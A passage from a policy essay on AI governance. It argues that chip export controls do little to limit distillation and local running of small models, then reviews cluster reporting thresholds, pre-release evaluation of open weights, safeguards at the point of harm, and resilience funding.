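Training a frontier model still takes a large cluster, since a single H100 would need centuries for DeepSeek-V4's main training run. Distilling a small model takes much less computation. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, one RTX PRO 6000 workstation card could perform the 9 × 10²¹ FLOP used to distil Nemotron 3 Nano 4B in about nine months, and eight cards could do it in about a month. Distillation still requires a good teacher model, which someone has to train on a cluster first. Chip controls can therefore affect who advances the frontier, but they do little to limit who makes small models from those that others have released.

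The number of chips someone has also limits how many copies of a model they can run, but this limit is much weaker for small models. An RTX 5090 gaming card reads 1,792 gigabytes per second. With an 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, the weights take 4.5 gigabytes, and the caches for 64 conversations take another 12.8 at 0.2 gigabytes each. Reading all of this takes 9.7 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth would allow all 64 copies to generate about 100 tokens per second each. A thousand copies would need only 16 cards. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 800 gigabytes for its weights alone at 4 bits, nearly three times the memory of a Rubin chip. Counting chips is therefore a good way to estimate who can run the largest models at scale, but it is of little use for small models.

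The remaining argument for controls is that they delay the spread of dangerous abilities. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that export controls can do this but may not contain those abilities permanently, and that the controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same. Local models trail the best ones by roughly 6 to 12 months on standard tests, which gives governments and companies some warning. But the Chip Security Act took 19 months from its introduction to reach the final defence bill, and the March text would allow another year before its main requirement applied. At that pace, a law written in response to a new ability would arrive after the ability had reached home computers. The warning is useful mainly to organisations that can act within months or have prepared in advance.

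### Options that remain

Governments can still set thresholds for large clusters. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The order did not specify a bit width, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the format. It takes about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, 25,000 Rubins at 16 bits, or fewer than 3,000 Rubins at 4 bits. A regulator who wanted a stable threshold would have to specify the format and revise the figure as chips improved. This option is cheap because the paperwork would fall on a small number of wealthy companies. It would not affect home users, so it would also do nothing about models that already run at home.

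Controls on releasing weights would apply at the last point where a developer can still prevent a model from spreading. A law could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, or to delay publication while others prepare. Current practice falls well short of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, while most met none. Mandatory testing would be relatively cheap for a large developer but could deter universities and small companies. Banning some releases would do much more harm, because researchers, businesses and people who want to keep their data private all rely on open weights. A national law also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing, and it can't recall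 weights that people have already downloaded.

Measures at the point of harm work regardless of which model someone used. A bank can confirm an unusual payment with the customer, an online platform can limit fake accounts, and a company that makes DNA to order can check both the sequence and the buyer. Sytsma similarly concludes that in the long run control depends less on the models than on whatever turns them into harm. These measures have to be built separately in every industry, and they subject honest customers to delays, identity checks and mistaken refusals. They also work poorly against harms that don't pass through any company or checkpoint, such as a deceptive message sent privately to one person.

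Some attacks will succeed anyway, so governments can also invest in limiting the damage. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a national AI strategy. For a hospital, this might mean tested backups and a way to treat patients while its computers are down. These preparations also help with ordinary failures and with attacks that don't involve AI, so the money is not wasted if forecasts about local models are wrong. But resilience needs funding every year, and its benefits are hard to see when nothing goes wrong. Many of the organisations that need it most, such as small hospitals and local governments, also have the least to spend.
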